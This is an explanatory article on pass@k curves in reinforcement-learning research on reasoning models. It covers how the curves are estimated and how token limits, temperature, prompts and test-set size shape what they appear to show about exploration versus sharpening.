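# Pass@k curves as a measure of exploration in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

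## What pass@k measures and why it is read as exploration

Pass@k is the share of problems in a test set that a language model solves at least once when it gets k attempts at each. Researchers devised it to grade computer programs written by models. Since 2025 it has also been the main evidence in a dispute over reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the scores. The dispute is over whether this training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. A pass@k curve, which plots pass@k against k, seems to distinguish the two, because in the second case the model should improve at k = 1 but not at k = 1,000. Most published curves come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

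### Attempts, verifiers and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Because of the random draws, a second attempt at the same problem may follow different reasoning and reach a different answer. Papers call an attempt a sample, a rollout or a completion.

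A verifier is a program that marks an attempt right or wrong. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the code against unit tests, which check the output for chosen inputs. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. A verifier that checks only the answer ignores the working, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer also gets a reward of 1.

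Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on these marks. Earlier methods scored outputs with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function and introduced the name RLVR. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was trained by applying rule-based rewards directly to a pretrained model, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. It is usually a pretrained model, though some studies start from one that has already been instruction-tuned.

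*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. For each problem, GRPO draws a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts in a group of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25, each correct attempt scores about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the attempts with positive scores and lowers that of the others. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model gets no direct signal from that problem.

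### From a success rate to a curve

Write p for a model's success rate on one problem: the probability that a single attempt solves it. Pass@1 is the average of p over the problem set. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the definition for larger budgets:

pass@k = the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. The model will therefore almost always fail the problem in a single attempt but is very likely to solve it at least once in 256.

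Real success rates vary this much within one test set. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, printed three Python problems on which Codex, their 12-billion-parameter code model, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these values:

| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
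| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% | 100% |

After ten attempts, most of the remaining rise comes from the hardest problem. The formula applies to each problem separately, and the averaging comes last. Putting the average success rate of 0.36 into the formula would give a pass@10 of about 99% instead of the correct 63%. In practice, researchers don't know p, so they estimate the curve from a finite number of attempts.

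### How a coding score became evidence about reasoning

Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal and colleagues, 2019), which dealt with turning pseudocode into working programs. *SPoC* gave a system a fixed number of trials and accepted a program only if it passed all the test cases. Tests suit code because many different programs can do the same job, and comparing a program's text with a reference solution can penalize a correct one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

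Chen and colleagues also pointed out that pass@k is the score of the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. A further-trained version of Codex wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. Choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, instead of using the oracle, solved only 44.5%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem and called the share of problems solved at least once "coverage". On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% as attempts increased from one to 10,000. They also noted that with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability reaches perfect coverage. A coverage figure should therefore be reported with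 its k, and no finite curve can show every problem a model could solve.

*DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO, on two sets of mathematics problems. Training improved single-attempt accuracy and Maj@K, the accuracy of the most common answer among K attempts, but not Pass@K. The paper tentatively suggested that training had promoted correct answers that were already among the model's likely outputs, without improving its fundamental capabilities. This result anticipated the RLVR findings, but it is weak evidence about RLVR itself because it covers only one model, trained with rewards from a learned reward model.

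A month later, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) reported a different pattern in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning improved both maj@1 and pass@96, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) had improved one at the expense of the other. Yet they too concluded that the models had failed to explore much beyond the solutions of the fine-tuned models they started from. Since pass@96 rose even though they judged exploration to be weak, readers should be cautious about treating the two as the same quantity.

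In April 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that average scores can underestimate a model that fails a hard problem in a few attempts but solves it in many. They used pass@k instead, counting any problem solved within k attempts as inside the model's reasoning boundary, and found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) says that pass@k then became a focal point for diagnosing the limits of RLVR.

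The sceptical account is called sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines it formally as any process that shifts a base model towards responses it is more certain of by its own measure. Writers on RLVR use the term more loosely, for training that moves probability towards solutions the base model already produces without adding new ones.

The dispute is still open. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that any update that raises pass@1 must leave the model with lower pass@k than the base model at large k, provided that each solution strategy is the only way to solve some problems and that the hardest problems depend on strategies that do worse than average overall. Whether real models meet those conditions has to be tested. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while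 pass@1 kept rising. It suggests that training first expands what the model can solve and then makes its correct answers more likely, which would make both sides right about different stages of training.

### Three things called exploration

Pass@1 is usually read as a measure of how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large k as a measure of how far its search reaches. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, has a chapter titled "Capability versus Reliability". In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) explicitly use pass@k as one measure of exploration ability, alongside entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 60 competition problems before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k did not improve, and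 they interpreted this as a decline in exploration. But they also write that a model with stronger exploration ability needs fewer attempts to solve a problem, and by that standard training that raises pass@1 improves exploration.

Calling pass@1 "reliability" is also imprecise, because a pass@1 of 50% may come from a model that solves half the problems every time or from one that solves every problem half the time. Only the first is reliable in the ordinary sense. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by treating pass@1 as accuracy and using a separate measure, pass^k, for the probability that all k attempts succeed. With a 90% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts all succeed only about 35% of the time.

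*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of exploration that other papers conflate. Historical exploration is trying varied attempts during training, while batch exploration is producing varied output at test time. A method can improve one without the other. A training bonus for answers that have rarely come up so far improves historical exploration and raises pass@1, but does not guarantee variety in the finished model. A penalty for repeating answers within a batch of attempts raises pass@k, but does not necessarily widen what the model tries during training.

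The finished model's pass@k curve can't show historical exploration, which has to be tracked during training. Song and colleagues counted the training problems that a model had solved at least once so far, and compared the count with what the base model solved in the same number of attempts. In experiments with one 7-billion and one 8-billion-parameter model, the model in training was ahead at first but ended up behind.

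Exploration can also mean discovery, or finding solutions that the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues have this meaning in mind when they compare RLVR with the systems that learned Go and Atari games by playing and developed their own strategies. Discovery is a claim about two models, so a single pass@k curve, however high, cannot show whether it occurred.

Pass@k measures only whether a model succeeds under repeated sampling. A model that gives 256 different wrong answers to a problem scores zero on it, and one that repeats a single correct solution 256 times scores the same as one that finds 256 distinct proofs. Because pass@k is averaged over problems, it can also fall when a model becomes able to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts for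 the first time, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 fell.

### What depends on success at large k

Success at large k still matters, most directly for training. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Flexibility Trap* that researchers take a base model's pass@k as a proxy for what reinforcement learning can reach because training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model samples it. For a problem with p = 0.01, the chance that a GRPO group contains a success is about 8% with eight attempts (the problem's pass@8) and about 47% with 64, the group size in DeepSeekMath (its pass@64).

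*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pass@k as a screening test for medical-record tasks. If pass@k on the training problems is low, the model gets supervised fine-tuning before RLVR. For tasks with only a few possible labels, the paper uses a stricter version of the test, because random guessing would otherwise be enough to pass.

A model's answers to a problem can change during training even when that problem provides no training signal. In experiments by Song and colleagues, answers to unsolved problems became less varied as the model concentrated on the problems it had solved, because the same parameters are used for all of them. A low success rate on a problem can therefore fall further before training rewards a correct attempt at it.

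Large k also matters to anyone who can make many attempts and check the results. In tests by Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250, with unit tests to identify the successes. Extra attempts helped less on mathematics word problems because the selection methods often failed to pick out the correct answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain with majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

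Single attempts may also understate what a base model can do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) scores base models on hard problems by pass@k with many attempts, because they often make formatting errors and their results vary widely between attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found that with a better sampling procedure and no training, base models roughly matched the single-attempt performance of models trained by reinforcement learning. So some of what looks like new ability after RLVR may already have been present in the base model.

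The set-up around the model affects how much of that ability shows up. Oh and colleagues gave eight base models a light harness (a simple system prompt and a more lenient parser for their tool calls). On BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns, average pass@32 rose from 15% to 49% with no change to the models. On ACEBench, where the base models already did well without the harness, it fell from 89% to 88%.

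## Drawing the curve: samples, token limits and temperature

To draw a pass@k curve, researchers sample n attempts at each problem from the model, use the verifier to count the number c that are correct, and estimate every point on the curve from those counts. The curve depends on n and on the sampling settings, especially the maximum length of an attempt. Changing some of these settings can make a trained model look better or worse than its base model, even though neither model has changed.

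### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator together with Codex. For each problem it is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The height of the curve at k is the average of this quantity over all problems.

The n attempts can form C(n, k) groups of k, and C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. The formula therefore gives the share of groups that contain at least one success. Each group consists of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that a group contains a success is the true pass@k. Averaging over the groups doesn't change the expected value, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true pass@k.

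Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts and we want to estimate pass@5. The attempts form 252 possible groups of five, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. With n in the hundreds, the binomial coefficients become enormous, and multiplying fractions is easier. If we pick five of the ten attempts one at a time without replacement, the chance that all five are failures is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.222, which again gives an estimate of 1 − 0.222 = 0.778.

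Putting c/n in place of p in the definition of pass@k gives a plug-in estimate that is too low on average. Here it is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.672. The estimate amounts to picking five attempts with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be picked more than once. One example can't show the bias, since 0.672 would be correct if p were exactly 0.2. The bias appears when we average the estimate over all the counts that a model with p = 0.2 might produce in ten attempts.

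| Successes in 10 attempts | Probability when p = 0.2 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 1 | 0.99 or more |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The unbiased estimator averages 0.672, the true value, while the plug-in estimate averages almost eight percentage points less because (1 − p)^k is convex in p. If c/n is too low, it raises the estimated probability of failure by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The bias shrinks as n grows relative to k.

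### How many attempts to draw

One could also draw exactly k attempts per problem and record whether any succeeded. This method is also unbiased, but it is noisy because each problem scores either 0 or 1. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show that with n attempts at one problem, the estimate of pass@n has variance (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), whereas the estimate of pass@1 has variance p(1 − p)/n. For a problem with p = 0.01, whose pass@64 is 47%, an estimate from 64 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.50, about the largest that a score of 0 or 1 can have. With 256 attempts and the unbiased estimator, the standard deviation falls to 0.22.

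Many published pass@k curves are noisy at the right-hand end, where readers look to see whether the base model has overtaken the trained one. Yue and colleagues set n, the number of attempts per problem, equal to the largest k they plotted: 1,024 for two sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AMC23, and 128 for larger sets such as MATH500. The estimator reduces the noise in the left and middle of those curves, but at the last point every problem still counts as 0 or 1. Drawing more attempts than the largest k would reduce the noise there too, but would take proportionally more compute.

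A pass@k curve can be smooth but imprecise, because the estimates at different k come from the same attempts. On a given problem, the number of correct attempts, c, determines the estimate at every k. Kazdan and colleagues prove that when some attempts succeed and some fail, the estimate at one k also determines the estimates at the others. One model's lead at twenty neighbouring points is therefore much weaker evidence than a lead in twenty independent comparisons.

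Papers also differ in the largest k they plot. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, plot k up to 32 and call this large enough to capture a model's ability to explore. That may be enough to rank training methods against one another, but it is low for a comparison with the base model. Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-evaluated four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. The base models' curves first overtook theirs between k = 25 and k = 74, and three of the four crossovers came after k = 32.

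### What n attempts leave open

The estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, because n attempts contain no groups of k to count. Any part of the curve past n is therefore extrapolated.

Rare successes make such forecasts hard. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability p = 0.001 per attempt and another with p = 0.00001. In 256 attempts, the model has a 77% chance of never solving the first and a 99.7% chance of never solving the second. In 4,096 attempts, it has about a 98% chance of solving the first at least once, but only about a 4% chance of solving the second. An evaluation with n = 256 will most likely record zero successes for both problems, and those results can't distinguish them.

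Adding problems doesn't make up for having too few attempts per problem. Suppose a model gets one attempt per problem and solves half of them. It may have a 50% chance on every problem, in which case pass@2 is 75%, or it may always solve half of them and never the rest, in which case pass@2 is 50%. A million more problems with one attempt each wouldn't show which is true. Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If p is the model's success rate on a problem, n attempts per problem can reveal the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ over the pool of problems, but nothing more about how p is distributed. Pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k, so when k exceeds n, a range of pass@k values fits the data except in special cases, even with unlimited problems.

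Singh and Singh examined how wide the range is in practice using the public data from *Large Language Monkeys*, which contain 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated which values of pass@1000 would be compatible with 16 or 64 attempts per problem. The table converts their failure rates into pass@1000.

| Model and problem set | pass@1000 in the full data | Range left open by n = 16 | Range left open by n = 64 |
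|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5–100% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

With 16 attempts per problem, the range on CodeContests is 27 points wide. The ranges for n = 64 are less reassuring than they look, because they assume we know exactly how often each count of successes from 0 to 64 occurs. That would require an unlimited supply of problems, and the test sets have only 127 to 140. For evaluations of that size with n = 16, Singh and Singh computed a deliberately conservative 95% interval that assumes nothing about the distribution of success rates. For the 8B model on MATH, it typically ran from 58% to nearly 100%.

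Singh and Singh also found no simple rule for when forecasting is safe. The risk comes from problems with success rates roughly between 1/k and 1/n, where successes are too rare to show up in n attempts but common enough to matter in k. But in one synthetic test, they kept all the hard problems fixed and changed only the success rates of the easy ones, and the relative width of the range at n = 16 still varied by a factor of 28.

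### Forecasting methods and their assumptions

Forecasts of pass@k for k greater than n assume either a shape for the curve or a distribution of success rates across problems. Kazdan and colleagues compared three forecasting methods on data with 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and efforts to make models comply with harmful requests.

The most common method is log-log regression, which fits a straight line to log(pass@k) against log k and extends it to larger k. It assumes the curve already follows a power law in the range measured. The usual regression also treats the pass@k estimates as independent and equally noisy, and they are neither. In the comparison, the method's forecasts often rose above 100%.

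Another method, from Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), assumes that success rates follow a rescaled beta distribution. Two parameters set the shape of the distribution between 0 and 1, and a third rescales it. The method sorts the estimated rates c/n into bins and fits the curve to the bins. When Kazdan and colleagues extended it to forecasting, its forecasts were consistently too low at large k.

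Their own method keeps the beta distribution but fits it directly to the success counts, as a beta-binomial model. It also makes each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, since hard problems determine the curve at large k. Its forecasts came closest to the measured values. But Kazdan and colleagues point out that even with unlimited attempts the forecast may not equal the true pass@k, because the success rates on a real test set may not follow a beta distribution. The method also requires fresh, independent attempts, so it can't be used for systems that revise their work after feedback.

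Singh and Singh tested the beta-binomial assumption separately, without the targeted sampling. Fitted to 64 attempts per problem, the distribution predicted that Llama-3-70B-Instruct would fail 0.001% of GSM8K problems at k = 1,000, but the actual figure was about 0.2%. A single problem with a success rate of 13 in 10,000 accounted for the failures, and Llama solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to such a set assigns almost no probability to one isolated hard problem. On MATH, the forecasts of pass@1000 were instead too low, by about 2.2 points for the 8B model and 1.3 points for the 70B model. Errors of that size are tolerable in a cost estimate, but they are as large as the differences between base and trained models that people use these curves to detect.

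Bayesian methods state the assumption explicitly as a prior, a distribution over success rates chosen before seeing the data. Hariri and colleagues (2026), for example, have proposed evaluating and ranking models with a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. A prior is useful for expressing uncertainty within the range of the data, but when k exceeds n, the estimate can depend mostly on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard default that amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, a problem with no success in 256 attempts has a 76% chance of at least one success in the next 4,096, though the data are also consistent with a chance of 5% or 99%. The choice of prior can matter even with 10,000 attempts. On CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no success, Singh and Singh found that pass@1000 was 28.7%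 with the raw success rates and 32.2% after smoothing them with the Jeffreys prior.

Yang tested a more flexible method on a harder task, forecasting the difference between two models. He used 256 attempts at each of 3,000 problems to estimate the joint distribution of success rates before and after training, without assuming a beta shape. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and five versions trained from it, four with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning. He recorded the forecasts before drawing 4,096 new attempts at the hard problems.

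The forecasts were roughly accurate for k close to n. The GRPO models were forecast to fall behind the base model between k = 196 and k = 321, and the measured points were between 178 and 234. At k = 4,096, some forecasts had the wrong sign. One GRPO model was forecast to lead the base model by 1.2 points but trailed it by 0.3, and the fine-tuned model was forecast to trail by 0.3 points but led by 0.8. The 90% intervals contained every measured value, but they were about six points wide, ten times the size of the effects.

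The forecast can be sensitive to whether a problem's success rate is zero or just very low, a difference that the two rare successes above illustrate. For ProRL, an RLVR-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, the fit assigned a success rate of exactly zero to a small share of problems. Yang changed that rate to just above 1/256. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, but the forecast crossing moved from k = 58 to k = 288. The same change moved the crossing for DeepScaleR-1.5B only from 27 to 30, because that model had a larger deficit at large k.

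Measuring pass@k at large k requires many attempts only on the hard problems. Yang drew 4,096 attempts only for the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer in 256. The other 2,300 contribute practically nothing to a difference at k above 256, since every model almost certainly solves them within that many attempts. In total, Yang needed about 3.6 million attempts per model instead of 12.3 million.

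### The token limit

Singh and Singh stress that p depends on the whole evaluation, although the discussion so far has treated it as a property of the model and the problem. A different length limit, prompt, answer parser or scoring rule gives a different p, and so a different curve.

The token limit is the maximum length of an attempt. If an attempt reaches the limit before giving a final answer, the verifier marks it wrong. Base models and their trained versions often produce attempts of different lengths, so the same limit can lower pass@k far more for one than for the other.

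Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at three limits on the same 1,000 mathematics problems. (The base model here is a distilled one, which had learned from the output of a larger reasoning model before the reinforcement learning began.)

| Token limit | Base attempts cut off | Trained attempts cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Verdict |
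|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 points (k = 64) | No crossing |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visible crossing at k = 27, not statistically supported |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Crossing at k = 15, statistically supported |

With a limit of 8k tokens, training appears to have improved the model at every k, but at 32k the result looks like a textbook case of sharpening. More than half of the trained model's lead at k = 1 disappeared when the limit rose from 8k to 16k, so much of what an 8k evaluation would credit to better reasoning came from the base model reaching the token limit before it finished.

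The comparison across token limits has two flaws. Half of the problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data, and the 16k run had four times as many attempts per problem as the other two. When Yang repeated the 16k comparison on 500 fresh problems, the trained model stayed ahead up to k = 64. But the cut-off rates were measured on identical problems, and they leave little doubt about which model the short limit hurts.

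A token limit can distort a pass@k curve in two ways. If it cuts off half of the attempts that would have solved a hard problem, the success rate p halves and the model needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same pass@k, which shifts the curve to the right. If every correct solution is longer than the limit, p is zero and the model can't solve the problem however many attempts it gets.

The bias doesn't always favour the trained model. In a test on 542 programming problems, Yang found that DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL both had a higher pass@1 than the base model at 8k tokens, with no supported crossing of their curves with the base model's. When he lowered the limit to 2k, it cut off 50% of the base model's attempts and 61% to 82% of the trained models', and both trained models fell significantly below the base model at every k up to 64. Anyone who saw only the 2k curves would conclude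 that training had damaged the models.

Any pass@k comparison should therefore report how often each model hits the token limit. If the rates differ, one can test how much the cut-off answers could affect the result. Yang did this for DeepScaleR-1.5B on 1,060 new competition problems at 32k tokens, where the base model still hit the limit in 7.8% of attempts and the trained model in 0.7%. He assumed that some share of the base model's failed, cut-off attempts would have been correct with more tokens. The crossing of the two curves remained statistically supported for any share up to 83%. Above that, the trained model's lead at small k was too small to establish, so a crossing was no longer supported.

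Restricting the comparison to problems on which neither model hits the token limit changes the test. Only 342 of the 1,060 problems qualified, and on those the trained model's lead at k = 1 shrank from 7.6 points to 1.8. These 342 are probably the easier problems, which leave less room for either model to lead.

Truncation matters less for models that write short solutions. With a limit of 8k tokens, the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reach the limit in at most 2% of attempts. Yue and colleagues used the same base models with a limit of 16,384 tokens, so truncation is unlikely to explain their curves for those models.

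### Base models that do not stop

A longer token limit helps only if the model would eventually have finished. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, hit the limit in 78.4% of attempts when Yang allowed 8k tokens. With 32k tokens, it still hit the limit in 76.9% of attempts, and its pass@1 stayed at 4.3%.

This has a large effect on the comparison. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe, which applies RLVR directly to a pretrained model, raised its pass@k by 26 points at k = 1 and by 38 points at k = 128. For the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models of the same family, the curves of the base and trained models crossed. Training taught the smallest model to finish its answers, which is a real improvement, but the size of the gain is only weak evidence that the model also found new ways of solving problems. The results therefore don't establish that RLVR widens the search of small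 models and narrows that of larger ones.

Trained models can also fail to stop. Yang excluded a version of Mistral-7B because it did so in 1,008 of 1,024 attempts. An easy check is to raise the token limit and see whether the cut-off rate falls. It fell from 30.6% to 5.6% for DeepScaleR's base model but barely changed for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature and top-p also change the probabilities from which the software draws each token. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and one above 1 shifts it towards less likely ones. Top-p sampling then keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p (a threshold unrelated to the success rate). Yue and colleagues and Yang both used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

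Suppose the outcome of an attempt depends on one choice between two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The likely token leads to the right answer on problem A, and the unlikely one does on problem B.

| Setting | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 94% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 50% | 70% |
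| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The model's parameters and pass@1 are the same in all three rows, but pass@20 drops by 44 points. In the last row, the likely token alone exceeds the 0.95 threshold, so the software never draws the other one and problem B becomes unsolvable at any k. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that top-p can reduce the probability of an unusual but valid solution to exactly zero in the attempts drawn during training. Real solutions involve hundreds of such choices, often with several routes to the answer, so the effect is rarely this large. Still, if a model fails to solve a problem in thousands of attempts at top-p 0.95, that doesn't prove it gives every solution a negligible probability.

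One can test for this by setting top-p to 1.0, which turns it off. Yang did so for 22 problems that the base model had solved and ProRL had not. He raised the attempts to 4,352 per problem, including 2,048 with top-p off, and ProRL still never solved 13 of the 22 problems.

The best temperature differs between models, so a single shared setting may favour one of them. When Yue and colleagues varied the temperature, the base model got worse above 1.0 because its text became less coherent, while the trained model's performance stayed fairly stable. A comparison at a high temperature would therefore favour the trained model. A low temperature can hurt the trained model at large k, because it further concentrates probabilities that training has already concentrated. Training and test temperatures can also differ. Yue and colleagues sampled at 1.0 in their own training runs and then tested at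 0.6, as Yang did with his GRPO models.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's lower entropy could explain why the curves cross. They raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Lower entropy therefore explains only part of the gap, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and the one trained version they tested.

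Temperature also affects other analyses of the same attempts. Yang fitted a line relating the log-odds of success before training to the log-odds after it. When he changed one GRPO model's test temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the slope rose from 1.67 to 2.40. Varying the GRPO group size from 4 to 16 changed the slope less.

A fairer design is to try several temperatures for each model and compare the best curves. Each model's temperature should be chosen on separate problems, because picking the highest of several noisy curves on the test set inflates the result. If the budget allows only one temperature per model, matching the models' entropy, as Yue and colleagues did, is a reasonable check.

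### The prompt

RLVR trains a model with a particular prompt, so the trained model has practised with it and the base model hasn't. Yue and colleagues gave both models the prompt from training, or the benchmark's default. They left out the worked examples commonly used to test base models, which might have changed how the base model reasons. Without them, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical output. Yang instead used each model's official chat template, with a standard instruction to put the final answer in a box. Sharing a prompt keeps the input identical, while using separate templates tries to give each model the input that suits it, and either choice can bias the comparison.

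Formatting failures mostly lower the left side of the curve. Suppose a base model reasons correctly in half of its attempts at a problem, but only a tenth of those correct attempts give the answer in a form the verifier can read. Its success rate is 5%, and its pass@64 is 96%. Training that taught it only the format would raise pass@1 from 5% to 50% and pass@64 by less than four points. On a plot, this change would be hard to distinguish from sharpened reasoning. Scoring the base model with a second prompt or a more lenient parser shows how much of the gain at k = 1 depends on the format.

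The wording of the problem may also matter. Le and colleagues had a language model rephrase each training question in three ways. When they pooled the attempts at all four versions, every attempt got the same reward 18.6% less often with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 13.8% less often with Qwen3-4B-Base. They attribute this to rephrasing changing how hard the model finds a question, but their measurement doesn't separate that from the effect of having more attempts. The pooled groups had 32 attempts instead of eight, which alone would have a large effect. With a success rate of 5%, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time, while 32 attempts all fail only 19% of the time.

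### The number of problems

Many of the best-known curves come from very small test sets. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and at large k one lucky attempt in a thousand can change whether a problem counts as solved. Yue and colleagues list 23 AIME24 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve and 19 that its RL-trained version could, a gap of four problems, or 13 points.

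Drawing more attempts makes the result for those 30 problems more precise, but it doesn't make the problems more representative of competition mathematics. If a model can solve half of all such problems, its score has a standard error of about nine points on a random set of 30 and 1.5 points on a set of 1,060. Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this error, because many of the same problems are hard for both. How to divide a budget between problems and attempts depends on the statistical test.

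These differences are small. On the 1,060 competition problems, Yang found that DeepScaleR-1.5B trailed its base model by two percentage points at k = 128, or 21 problems. On a 30-problem test, the same gap would be 0.6 of a problem.

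## Reading the slope: what makes a curve steep or flat

The slope of a pass@k curve depends only on how the model's success rates are spread over the problems. Very different models can have the same spread, so the slope alone doesn't show whether a model is still exploring, although readers often take a steep curve as a sign that it is and a flat one as a sign that training has narrowed its search.

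### The gain from one more attempt

An extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed. For a problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)^k. The gain from one more attempt is therefore

pass@(k+1) − pass@k = average over problems of p(1 − p)^k

A problem that the model always solves (p = 1) or never solves (p = 0) adds nothing to the slope. Problems with p = 1/(k+1) add the most. At k = 1, these are problems the model solves half the time, and at k = 100, they are problems it solves about once in 100 attempts.

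For the first step, the gain is the average of p − p². If m is pass@1 and Var(p) is the variance of the success rates over the problems, the average of p² is m² + Var(p), so

pass@2 − pass@1 = m(1 − m) − Var(p)

If two models have the same pass@1, the one whose success rate per problem, p, has the larger variance has a curve that starts flatter. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares the two extremes at a pass@1 of 50%. If every problem has p = 0.5, the variance is zero and a second attempt adds 25 percentage points. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, the variance is 0.25, the largest possible, and a second attempt adds nothing.

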